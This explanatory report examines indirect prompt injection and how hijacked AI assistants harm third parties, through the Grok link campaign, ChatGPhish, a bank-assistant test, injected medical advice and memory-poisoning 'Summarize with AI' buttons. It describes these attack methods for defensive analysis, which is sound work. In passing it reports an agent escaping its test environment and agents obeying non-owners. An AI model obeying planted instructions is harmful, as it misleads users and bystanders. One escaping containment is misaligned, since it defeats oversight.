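# Hijacked AI assistants and the harm they pass on to third parties

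## Who can be harmed when an AI assistant is hijacked

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system that reads and writes text. The attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction, although the attacker has no authority to instruct it. The injection is "indirect" when that text is in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email.

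Suppose a small shop uses an AI assistant to send delivery updates to its customers. The assistant opens an email that looks like a notice from the courier but contains a note, easy for a person to miss, telling any AI model that reads it to send customers to a new tracking page, which belongs to the attacker. The assistant sends its usual updates, each with the customer's real order number and a link to the attacker's page. The shopkeeper doesn't notice, and some customers click the link and enter their card details.

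A hijacked assistant carries out an attacker's aim because of content it has read, while appearing to work normally. Advice to the public tends to focus on what the assistant's own user could lose. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), for example, describes an assistant with access to someone's inbox that sends that person's bank statements to the attacker. In the shop example, the shop's own files and money are untouched, but the people the assistant wrote to lose money, and they may not know that an AI assistant sent the messages.

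### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Programmers met a similar problem in databases decades ago. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by keeping the visitor's text in a slot that the database engine can never read as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why nothing equivalent exists for language models. A model receives a single run of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The shop's instructions and the courier's email arrive in the same run, and nothing marks one as a command and the other as material to work on. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) attributes the attack to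 the same cause, a context that combines instructions and data "without an enforced boundary between them".

Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to give priority to its proper instructions and by labeling outside text. But the underlying technology does not itself distinguish between the two, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. On his view, a better comparison is the "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. The shop's assistant fits this description because it can send mail from the shop's address, which the attacker cannot do directly.

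Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect attack in *Not what you've signed up for*, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also credits them with being first. They grouped the threats by the attacker's aim because they expected techniques to change faster than aims. They then tested many of the threats on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time; on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code; and on mock applications they built with a simulated inbox and address book. To avoid affecting real users, they put the injected text only in local pages and prepared content.

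Greshake and colleagues foresaw much of the harm falling on people who do not run the assistant. A hijacked Bing Chat promised its user a gift card to lure them to a phishing page. The injected text gave only the goal, and Bing Chat wrote the persuasive messages itself. It also misreported its search results, slanted its answers to suit a political persona and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. A mock email assistant that read a message containing an injected prompt forwarded the prompt to the contacts in the address book. Greshake and colleagues thought automated defamation was already plausible but chose not to demonstrate it. The attack on Copilot was the weakest of the set, working in small examples but losing much of its effect in larger programs.

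These were demonstrations, and Greshake and colleagues reported no attack success rate, the share of attempted injections in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. They did note that their injections often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. The models they attacked are long out of date, but their list of harms is still relevant. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, has since repeated malicious links to the public, and in February 2026 a tampered release of the coding assistant Cline went out to developers.

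### Owners, principals and third parties

Whether a person counts as an outsider to an assistant depends on two separate questions, who runs it and whose instructions it should follow.

The owner is the person or organisation that runs the assistant and whose accounts and permissions it uses. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, use the word similarly, for the human operator who sets up an agent and can change or revoke its permissions. They distinguish the owner from the provider, the company that supplies the underlying model, and from non-owners, meaning everyone else who deals with the agent. For two weeks they let twenty researchers probe a handful of agents that had their own email and chat accounts. The failures they recorded included agents obeying non-owners.

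The term "principal" comes from the rules that developers write for their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, uses it for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the businesses and individuals that build on its models, and users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions from the company, the developer and the user in a similar order. By default, it gives no authority to untrusted content such as web pages, tool results and quoted text. Under *Claude's Constitution*, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should treat them as a fact about the email rather than follow them.

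A third party is any person or system, other than the owner, that receives or depends on the assistant's output. Some third parties are non-principals, whose instructions the assistant is not meant to follow. For instance, when Claude translates a conversation at a principal's request, the other speaker is a non-principal.

The same person can be both a principal and a third party. A customer who types a question into a shop's chatbot is a user, and therefore a principal; OpenAI gives the e-commerce chatbot as an example in its definition of a user. She is also a third party, because she does not run the chatbot, did not choose what it reads, and usually can't see the shop's instructions to it. The customer who receives the delivery email is neither owner nor principal, and she has no conversation in which to ask where the link came from. The same woman could be a principal in the chat on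 Monday and a non-principal when the email arrives on Tuesday, because her role depends on the exchange.

People harmed through a hijacked assistant fall mostly into three groups. The first is people who use an assistant that somebody else runs. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a controlled test on Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent €0.02 to a customer's account, with injected text in the payment description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and showed a phishing message that posed as the bank's own request to log in again. The bank's filters missed the text because it looked like ordinary payment data when examined in isolation. The bank has since fixed the flaw. Vissers and Van hamme write for Blue41, a company that sells protection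 against such attacks, but the case does show why these users are exposed. The false message appeared inside the bank's app and could refer to real transactions, which an ordinary phishing email cannot easily do.

People who only receive an assistant's messages or posts can also be harmed. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes the findings of Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher who earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws in customer-service chatbots. Some of those chatbots would email a transcript of the chat on request, and De Ceukelaire got them to send what amounted to a phishing message to somebody else from the company's own address. This was not an indirect injection, because De Ceukelaire typed the instruction into the chat. Either way, the recipient sees a genuine sender's address, which is what years of phishing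 advice have taught her to check.

The people furthest removed from a hijacked assistant are the users of software it helps to build, who may never have used an AI system themselves. Greshake and colleagues described how an attack could reach them. An attacker alters the public documentation of a popular software package, a programmer's assistant reads it, and the assistant's suggestions then contaminate new code.

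Some harm falls on people outside all three groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that places harmful orders because of what it read on a vendor's web page. A rival vendor loses sales, and if the goods matter to safety, the workers who use them are put at risk. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because neither the rival nor the workers had any part in the decision to let the agent place orders.

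### From planted text to harm

Several things must happen in order before a third party is harmed. An attacker plants text, and the assistant reads it and begins to serve the attacker (the hijack). The assistant then passes the attacker's link, code, claim or instruction on to the third party (the relay). The third party acts on it because it came from the assistant (reliance) and is harmed as a result. Different people can stop the process at each step, and some have a much better chance of doing so than others.

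Planting instructions for an AI assistant takes little effort, and attackers have begun to do it outside the laboratory. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection to any significant degree. Eleven months later Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. Mail filters and website moderators can remove some of these instructions. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction. Vissers and Van hamme recommend a blunter remedy, in which the owner withholds the payment description from the model if the assistant does not need it to answer the question.

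The developer is mainly responsible for preventing the hijack. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones and runs automated monitors that look for prompt injections, but it still describes the problem as unsolved.

The owner has the most power at the relay, because limits on what an assistant can do hold even when the model is fooled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts it this way: "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." David C passes on a more flexible rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it is processing. Under this rule, the shop's assistant could not have written to the customer list after opening an email from outside. That would have stopped the attack, but also much of the work the shop wanted done, since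 delivery updates depend on couriers' notices. Owners can choose weaker limits, such as allowing links only to addresses they have approved or having a person confirm each message. OpenAI often designs its agents to ask the user before they send an email, but the user sees a normal-looking update and has little to lose from a bad link in it.

The third party decides whether to rely on what a hijacked assistant tells them. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study in which people used a company chatbot that gave bad security advice, calls the user of a compromised chatbot "the next line of defence". For *Are You Sure?* (2026), researchers built a platform that gives people realistic tasks to do with an AI agent, without warning them that the test concerns security, and records how they respond when the agent deceives them. Participants in both settings know that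 they are dealing with an AI system. Someone who receives an email from a shop's assistant may not know this, and she cannot see what the assistant read before it wrote to her, so she is probably less able to protect herself.

Once a hijacked agent starts passing on harm, the extent of the damage depends on how soon someone stops it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent keeps placing them until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. In its example, the agent placed forty orders before anyone looked. The victims are often best placed to notice the problem, but they have few ways to report it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined, yet the people affected were rarely notified of the agent's act or able to challenge it.

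### Error, misuse and harm without an attacker

A false or harmful message from an assistant is not in itself a sign of hijacking. Greshake and colleagues mention that ChatGPT, in its early days, invented a sexual-harassment accusation against a law professor and wrongly stated that an Australian mayor had been in prison. Both men had reason to complain, but the model made these errors without any interference from an attacker.

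An owner can also deliberately turn an assistant on other people. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage against roughly thirty targets. That agent served its owner's purpose, whereas a hijacked assistant works against an owner who meant no harm. Other agents cause damage nobody asked for. The paper also cites an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

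Classifications of hijacking differ. Chocron and colleagues sort cases by what the owner intended, so hijacking, misconfiguration and rogue behaviour all count as unintentional harm. OpenAI groups a model "misled by a third party" with one that misunderstands its task, and separates both from one that understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. For the people harmed, the useful distinction is whether an outsider's text caused the act, because only those cases have an attacker to find and a planted text to remove.

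In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had assistants recommend one of three options to simulated users, and between paired runs they changed only the content that one option's supplier had attached to it. When that content included instructions to the assistant, users' approval of the option rose by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments tested. Because only the supplier's content changed, the experiment isolates the cause of the rise. The users were themselves language models, however, so the figures do not predict how people would choose. The tactic is also hard to separate from ordinary salesmanship, since the recommendations could be factually accurate and the user kept the final decision. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by authority, because a supplier's permission to publish content about its product does not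 include permission to direct somebody else's assistant.

A victim cannot run the task again without the planted text. She has the message she received, and the company that hosts the model has the logs, but Chocron and colleagues observe that neither can link the message to the logs alone. Even Hugging Face, which detected and contained the intrusion, could not tell from the attack traffic whose agent it was. OpenAI had separately noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

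## Malicious links repeated by Grok and ChatGPT

In September 2025, scammers paid the social network X to promote video posts, then got Grok, X's own chatbot, to publish their malicious links underneath. Most of the campaign took place in public threads, which made it easier to follow than cases where the victim of a hijacked assistant sees only the last message in a chain of events, as is usual. Nati Tal, who heads the research team at the security company Guardio, described the method in a September 3 post that ForkLog reproduces. He named it "Grokking", a word that machine-learning researchers already use for something unrelated.

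### How the links got past X's ban

X allowed text, images and video in promoted posts but banned links to guard against malvertising, in which criminals buy advertisements to spread malware and scams. According to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025), the scammers promoted adult videos as bait and put the link in a small "From:" field below the video player, which X apparently did not scan. Tal called it a mystery how the videos had passed X's review.

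Most viewers would overlook such a small field, so the scammers still had to make the link more visible. They replied to the post, tagged Grok and asked where the video came from. Grok found the address in the field and answered with the full, clickable link. The answer appeared publicly below the promoted video, from an account that X ran.

Reports differ slightly on who asked the question. Digitpatrox's *Threat actors abuse X’s Grok AI to spread malicious links*, a repost of an article by the security news site BleepingComputer, says the advertisers probably asked it. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, says they asked it from another account. The difference matters little, because an ordinary viewer who asked Grok the same question would presumably have received the same link.

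The links led to advertising networks that sent visitors to fake CAPTCHAs (the tests websites use to check that a visitor is human), malware that steals information, and other scams. Guardio concluded that the domains belonged to a single traffic distribution system, a service that routes visitors from one link to various destinations. Within a few days, it found hundreds of accounts posting links this way, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts. It told The Hacker News that the accounts seemed to post non-stop for several days until X suspended them, and that the operation looked "very organized".

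X ran every part of the system that the scammers used. It sold the promotion, displayed the unscanned field and operated the chatbot. The scam put viewers at risk, and most of them had not asked Grok anything.

### How far the links spread and what X did

Tal reported large audiences for these posts. The Hacker News mentions hundreds of thousands of impressions gained through paid promotion, and Hackread's *Scammers Exploit Grok AI With Video Ad Scam to Push Malware* reports over 5 million views for some campaigns. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so one person can account for several, and the count does not show how many people clicked a link or had a device infected.

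The figures also seem to cover the promoted posts, but the clickable link was in a reply below them. Someone who scrolled past the video without opening the thread may never have seen Grok's answer, although Tal wrote that the link was spreading "straight into millions of feeds and search results". Impressions also cannot establish the claim in eSecurity Planet's *Cybercriminals ‘Grok’ Their Way Past X’s Defenses to Spread Malware* that the method had "already exposed millions of people to malicious websites".

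Neither The Hacker News nor Hackread reports how many viewers clicked, or how many of those went on to run a download or type in a password, so the number of victims can't be estimated from their coverage. If one impression in 10,000 led to a click, 5 million impressions would produce 500 visits; at one in 1,000, they would produce 5,000. The scammers evidently thought the traffic was worth paying for, but that is a poor guide to how many people lost anything.

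X suspended accounts, though Guardio's description suggests that this often took days. Tal told BleepingComputer that he had reported the problem to X and had unofficial confirmation that Grok's engineers received the report. X did not answer BleepingComputer's questions before the article came out, and Global Current News reported the same a week after Tal's post. ThaiCERT's notice said that fixes were under way, but the BleepingComputer article it cites does not support this.

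X does not appear to have announced a fix since then, and nobody appears to have reported the campaign's return. But X may have fixed the problem without announcing it, and a smaller campaign could easily have gone unreported.

BleepingComputer's article lists several remedies. X could scan every field of a post and block hidden links, which would have stopped the campaign before Grok read anything. Grok could also check links against lists of known malicious addresses before repeating them. This check works wherever a link came from, but it catches only addresses that have already been identified, and these links passed through intermediaries before reaching the harmful page. Neither remedy requires the model to detect that someone is exploiting it.

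### Whether Grok was hijacked

A scammer asked Grok where a video came from, and Grok gave the address in the field marked "From:", which was accurate on its face. The planted text was a link and contained no instruction to the model. The scammer openly asked Grok to read it, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules define such a person as a user and therefore a principal. Grok did what this principal asked, and the problem was the principal's intent.

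Much of the case against calling this a hijack comes from Andrew Bolster, a senior research manager at the software security company Black Duck. He told Information Security Buzz that the planted content was not meant to compromise the model, only to use it "as an amplifier for uncontrolled content". He thought the method was closer to social engineering, the manipulation of people, than to a traditional security breach. SecureWorld's *Hackers Exploit Grok AI to Spread Malware Through Promoted Ads* (2025) likewise describes the scammers as exploiting trust without directly compromising the model.

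WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, classes the Grok case as indirect prompt injection because the harmful material was in data that the model processed as part of a legitimate task. The link did reach Grok that way. But WeLiveSecurity also defines prompt injection as giving a model malicious instructions in disguise, and this case involved no disguised instructions. The question to Grok was in plain view, and the unscanned field contained a link.

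A better argument for counting the case starts from the result. Grok did what the scammers wanted because of something it had read, and it appeared to be working normally throughout. Whether the field contained a command makes no difference to a person who clicked the link. Bolster himself went on to say that an office has been breached whether the intruder came in past the receptionist or through the window, but SecureWorld's shorter version of his comments omits this remark.

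Whether planted content caused the act is far too broad a test for hijacking. Grok meets it, because without the link in the field it would have had no malicious address to repeat. But so does a search engine that lists a fraudulent shop because of what the fraudster published, or a journalist who accurately quotes a liar. If all of these count as hijacked, the word means little more than having relied on a bad source.

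Training and monitoring against prompt injection would not have changed Grok's replies, because the field held no command for Grok to disregard or a monitor to detect. Grok lacked a check on whether the address was fit to publish under a promoted post. A chatbot could pass every test of its defences against injected instructions and still repeat malicious links as Grok did.

The Grok case is therefore better classed as a relay without a hijack. It still fits the "confused deputy", David C's preferred comparison for prompt injection, because a program can be tricked into using its authority for someone else without taking orders from the wrong person. Scammers could not put a link in the body of a promoted post, so they got Grok to publish one directly beneath it, with the standing of X's own account.

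Bolster also said Grok fit the "lethal trifecta", security specialists' term for a combination of access to private data, the ability to communicate externally and exposure to untrusted content. This combination is most dangerous to the people whose private data the system can reach. The Grok campaign involved no private data and required only that Grok read a stranger's post and reply in public. An owner can protect itself by keeping confidential files away from a public chatbot, but this does not protect the chatbot's readers from such attacks.

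The choice of definition also affects the statistics. WeLiveSecurity cites the analyst firm Gartner's claim that 32% of organisations had experienced prompt injection in the previous year. That figure is hard to interpret unless the organisations agreed on whether an incident like Grok's counts as prompt injection.

### False alerts in ChatGPT's summaries

ChatGPT followed a planted command in an attack that the security company Permiso disclosed on May 29, 2026. In Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, the researchers added text to a web page, opened the page in Firefox and used a menu option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary and then, as the added text had directed, a false notice that a new device had been added to the user's account. The notice included a link to an address the researchers had chosen.

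The attack combined two faults. First, the model treated part of a web page as an instruction, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection. Second, the ChatGPT website didn't show when links and images came from someone else's page. ChatGPT's answers use Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and the website turned any Markdown link or image into a live one. A user therefore saw the false alert in the same typeface and tone as the summary above it. Firefox only passed the page to ChatGPT, and Permiso says the browser was not at fault.

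The display problem also affected images. The website fetched them automatically, so an attacker who stored an image on their own server could see the user's internet address, browser type and when ChatGPT produced the answer. Permiso also had ChatGPT show a QR code, which it considers more dangerous than a link because the user opens the address on a phone, bypassing the protections in the desktop browser. After the Grok case, WeLiveSecurity advises users to hover over a link and check its real destination before clicking, but this doesn't work with a QR code.

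Permiso ran the test on the description page of a project on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and then on its own web page about Kosovo to check that the result wasn't specific to GitHub. The attack worked on both pages. These were simulations in which the researchers played the victim, and Permiso reported examples but no attack success rate. Permiso has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security products, but CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) reports that The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the behaviour on the day of the disclosure.

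eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) says that the issue "does not compromise ChatGPT itself". This is right if it means that nobody broke into OpenAI's systems. But the model took orders from a web page, which Grok never did, and it was Grok that eSecurity Planet described as hijacked. The press had the two labels roughly the wrong way round.

Permiso's timeline also describes OpenAI's response. Permiso first reported the flaw on April 29 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for others. In the report's title, Permiso claimed, among other things, cross-site scripting, a more serious flaw in which an attacker's code runs inside a trusted website. The next day OpenAI replied that the report lacked the detail needed to reproduce the problem and marked it "Not Reproducible". On May 1 Permiso sent a revised version with screenshots and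 fuller steps, and dropped cross-site scripting from the title. That version was first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of a previously reported issue. On May 7 Permiso asked to discuss the wider impact further, and three weeks later it published its findings.

The timeline does not identify the earlier report, which could have been Permiso's own of April 29 or someone else's. The "duplicate" label therefore does not show whether OpenAI knew of the problem before Permiso contacted it. PointGuard AI's *Any Web Page Can Turn ChatGPT Into a Phisher* notes that nobody had confirmed a fix at the time of disclosure. OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly or announced a fix since. It may have changed how ChatGPT displays links and images without connecting the change to Permiso's report, so the attack may no longer work as Permiso described it.

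The display is the easier of the two faults to repair. Whatever the model writes, a website can label links that come from a summarised page or refuse to load images from unknown servers. A false alert would still appear as text, but it could do the reader much less harm.

### When the harm goes beyond the user

ChatGPhish first endangers the person who asked for the summary. Like the customer in the Bunq test, who saw a phishing message inside her own bank's app, she does not run the assistant. But she chose the page, and she can open it again and look for the alert. On X, the person who asked Grok the question wanted the malicious link to appear, and everyone else in the thread was a potential victim.

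The simplest way for a private ChatGPT answer to reach other people is for the user to pass it on. Suppose an office manager asks for a summary of a supplier's web page and pastes the answer into a message to twenty colleagues. If the answer included an alert about her own account, she would probably notice it and delete it. But in another of Permiso's tests, the summary ended with a phishing link under the heading "Additional Resources", which looks like a normal part of a summary. If she left the link in, her colleagues would receive it from someone they know, with no sign that it came from a stranger's web page.

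Third parties are more exposed when no employee reads the assistant's answer first. WeLiveSecurity gives the example of a customer-service bot that searches forum posts to answer a customer's question and returns a phishing link that somebody posted there. The company loses nothing at that moment, and the customer has every reason to think the company recommended the site. This case resembles the Grok campaign much more than a private summary does, because the people who read the answer did not choose its sources.

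Harm can also spread to other people after the first victim follows the link. WeLiveSecurity lists account takeover among the likely results of the links Grok posted. If the office manager types her work password into a false login page, the attacker can read her customers' records and write to her contacts in her name. The harm to these people comes from the stolen password, as it would after any successful phishing email, and they never see anything the assistant wrote.

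Permiso's tests showed that ChatGPT could display an attacker's link to a user. They did not cover any of these later stages, so they don't show how often such a link would spread beyond that user.

### Whether people trust a link more when an assistant gives it

The reports on both cases assume that an assistant's name makes a link more persuasive. Tal called Grok a "system-trusted" account. Permiso described trust transferring from raw content to polished AI output. Ben Hutchison, a consultant at Black Duck, told Information Security Buzz that people often rely too much on AI assistants and that the scammers benefited from this.

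Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, made the argument in more detail for Google's Gemini assistants. They sent emails, calendar invitations and shared documents containing injected instructions, and demonstrated 14 harmful outcomes that followed when the user asked the assistant an ordinary question. In one, the user asked about upcoming events and then thanked the assistant, which replied by recommending an investment in a project on the fundraising site Kickstarter, with a clickable link. They reasoned that an attacker could use the same method to send people to a page that collects passwords or card numbers. People know to be wary of links in emails and texts, they argued, but see Google's assistant as trusted and may be more willing to enter sensitive information on a page it offers.

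The study did not measure users' trust. Nassi and colleagues ran every experiment on their own accounts, to avoid harming anyone, and recruited no participants. They inferred that phishing was possible from the Kickstarter demonstration, in which the link went to a real fundraising page. They are suitably cautious, writing that users "may be more likely" to give up their details.

Their risk scores do not capture the effect either. Nassi and colleagues calculate the likelihood of an attack as the average of six ratings from 0 to 3, which cover the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target and preparation time, and how much the victim has to do. Most attacks get 2 for the last item, because the victim only has to ask about her email or calendar. Phishing gets 0, because she must also type in her details, and this lowers its likelihood from "very likely" to "likely".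 Combined with a "critical" effect on privacy, that makes the overall risk "very high". None of the six ratings measures how far the victim believes the assistant. If Nassi and colleagues are right about trust, they have underestimated how likely phishing through Gemini is to succeed.

Nassi and colleagues reported the findings in February 2025. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", but by late June the company said it had introduced more confirmations for sensitive actions, classifiers that look for injected instructions, and stricter handling of web addresses. The stricter handling of addresses is the most relevant to malicious links. Like the check that Grok lacked, it can apply to an address even when the model has not detected a problem. Google said it had validated the defences in extensive internal testing, but its statement gives no figures.

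To measure the effect of trust, researchers would need to show comparable people the same link from different sources, such as an assistant, an unknown account and an email, and count how many click and how many then enter their details. Click counts from the Grok campaign, if X released them, would not isolate this effect, because many of those who clicked presumably wanted to see the rest of the video and might have followed the link whoever had posted it.

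Tal also said that Grok's replies improved the malicious sites' search rankings and their domain reputation, the record that automated filters use to classify an address as safe or unsafe. If he is right, the campaign could have reached people who never opened X, through a search engine that ranked the site higher or a filter that let it through. The claim is plausible because search rankings depend partly on who links to a site, but Tal's published remarks include no before-and-after rankings. The effect on human readers is easier to study, and experiments on whether people follow an assistant's bad advice come closer to measuring it.

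## Medical and product advice altered by hidden instructions

Altered advice is harder to catch than a malicious link because it contains no address for a filter to check. If an assistant recommends the wrong drug to a patient or the wrong supplier to a buyer, the recommendation looks like any other answer. Only someone who knows the subject can see the mistake, and people who ask for advice often lack that knowledge.

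### Dangerous drug advice in simulated consultations

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in the medical journal JAMA Network Open in December 2025, is the most direct test of this problem. Lee, Jun and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for help. They ran each scenario on three models, three times with planted text and three times without it, which made 216 simulated dialogues. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, lightweight versions of the kind that health services with little money often use.

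Each dialogue had six turns. The patient described a complaint, went through an assessment and asked for treatment in turn three. The researchers' code added the planted text to that request. The model made its main recommendation in turn four, the patient asked about safety in turn five, and the model gave follow-up advice in turn six. An attack succeeded if the model recommended something unsafe in turn four, and persisted if the model still recommended it in turn six.

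In the milder scenarios, the planted text used the patient's details to make an unsuitable remedy seem reasonable. In the five most dangerous, it included invented research, such as a fake meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) or extracts from nonexistent guidelines.

With planted text, the models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without it. The attack succeeded in every dialogue with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and in 30 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku. In 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues (69.4%), the models repeated the bad advice even after the patient asked about safety. Claude 3 Haiku repeated it in 14 of 36 dialogues, and the other two models in 30 and 31.

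| What the planted text promoted | Recommended in turn four | Still recommended in turn six |
|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng, a herbal remedy, for conditions such as diabetes or bleeding (5 scenarios) | 45 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Oxycodone, an opioid, for a cough, headache or toothache (4 scenarios) | 33 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy (2 scenarios) | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
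| Meperidine, an opioid, alongside an antidepressant with which it interacts dangerously (1 scenario) | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Even without planted text, 10 of 36 opioid dialogues contained mildly inappropriate advice in turn six, so the attack added roughly 22 percentage points there, not 50. The paper seems to have swapped two totals. It gives a success rate of 91.7% for scenarios with "extremely high" potential harm, but its list of scenarios implies 42 of 45, or 93.3%. The difference doesn't affect the main finding that these models recommended the most dangerous drugs nearly as readily as they recommended ginseng.

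Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of October 2025. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects, and the patient in this scenario was pregnant and had nausea. With the planted text, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in five runs out of five, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four out of five. In the remaining run, Claude began to follow the planted text and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide without the planted text.

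Each model was tested only five times, and even five successes out of five are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 48%. The results also can't show whether newer models resist better or worse than older ones, because Lee and colleagues had refined the attack and moved it to the patient's first message. Claude 3 Haiku had refused to recommend thalidomide in all three of its attacked dialogues, but it faced an easier version of the attack. All of these models are now more than a year old, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that updates may have changed how vulnerable they are.

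### What the attacker had to control

In both parts of the experiment, the planted text entered through the patient's own message. Lee and colleagues had in mind malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, that rewrites what she types before it reaches the model. This attack is harder than planting text on a web page, because the attacker must first get software onto the patient's device or into the service she uses. Someone with that much control could also mislead her without using the model.

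The route also affects what we can learn about defences from the experiment. Training a model to ignore commands in outside documents could not have helped, because the planted text arrived with the user's authority. The model's only grounds for refusing were what the text asked for, since thalidomide is dangerous in pregnancy whoever suggests it. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a model rejects a dangerous medical claim backed by forged evidence. Failing to do so matters to patients, but it is a different weakness from the one that let a web page put a false alert into ChatGPT's summary.

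In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) compared hostile instructions in the user's message with hostile instructions in a document that the model consults, such as a poisoned guideline update. They ran their benchmark of medical questions on 13 models that anyone can download, and had another language model grade the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. A grade of 2 or above counted as a successful attack, and 3 or above as severe clinical harm.

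With no defence in place, Qwen-2.5-72B gave a severely harmful answer in 65.7% of cases when the attacker's instructions were in the user's message, but in only 7.8% when they were in a document. The attack through documents still succeeded in 53.1% of cases, but most of those answers had moderate faults, often in how they framed or cited the evidence. The attack success rate alone would therefore greatly overstate the model's danger to patients.

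The rate of severe harm from planted documents ranged from 1.6% to 64.1% across models, and was highest for MMed-Llama-3-8B, a model specially trained on medical text. Defences also had unpredictable effects. When Lee, Jang and Choi told models to give their own instructions priority over documents, severe harm fell from 7.8% to 1.6% for Qwen-2.5-72B but rose from 64.1% to 71.9% for MMed-Llama.

Results for the two routes are not exactly comparable, because Lee, Jang and Choi built the two sets of cases from different collections of medical questions. More than a fifth of the main grader's verdicts about severe harm from documents did not match those of other language models, and the benchmark counted answers as unsafe when the grader failed to return a usable score. Each document test began with the poisoned document already in the model's input, so the rates don't account for how hard it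 is for an attacker to get it there.

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes tests of 20 models. The models accepted false medical claims more often in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations. If they respond to planted text the same way, it would be more dangerous in a hospital's own records than on a public forum.

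Lee and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including checks on the model's output. Such a check could catch a recommendation of thalidomide in pregnancy, whatever had caused it, because the rule against it is simple and absolute. Catching a manipulated recommendation of red ginseng would be much harder, because some weak evidence supports it and a model might mention it without having been manipulated.

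### Buttons that tell an assistant whom to trust

Outside the laboratory, companies have used a similar method to promote themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, so this instruction could influence an answer weeks later.

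As in the JAMA Network Open experiment, the model receives the planted text as if the user had written it. This time the attacker needs no malicious software, because the visitor sends the text herself by pressing a button that she thinks only requests a summary.

Microsoft examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, including one that sells security products. Several prompts promoted sites that give health or financial advice, and the most aggressive were written to save whole passages of marketing copy in the assistant's memory. Free tools generate these buttons, which Microsoft thinks explains how quickly they spread. The true number of companies is probably higher, because the count misses website buttons whose links nobody emailed.

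These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people pressed a button, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any assistant later changed a recommendation because of it. Microsoft showed an assistant saving a fictional website as a trusted source, but found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It also found that in several cases its own assistant, Copilot, no longer behaved as people had reported.

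Microsoft's examples of harm are hypothetical. In one, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier that a manipulated assistant recommended. In another, a small business fails after its owner puts its reserves into cryptocurrency on an assistant's advice. Both are conceivable, but telling an assistant to trust a source does not amount to telling it to recommend a ruinous investment, and a company would normally get more than one opinion before signing a contract of that size. Microsoft also sells the security software it suggests organisations use to search for these links.

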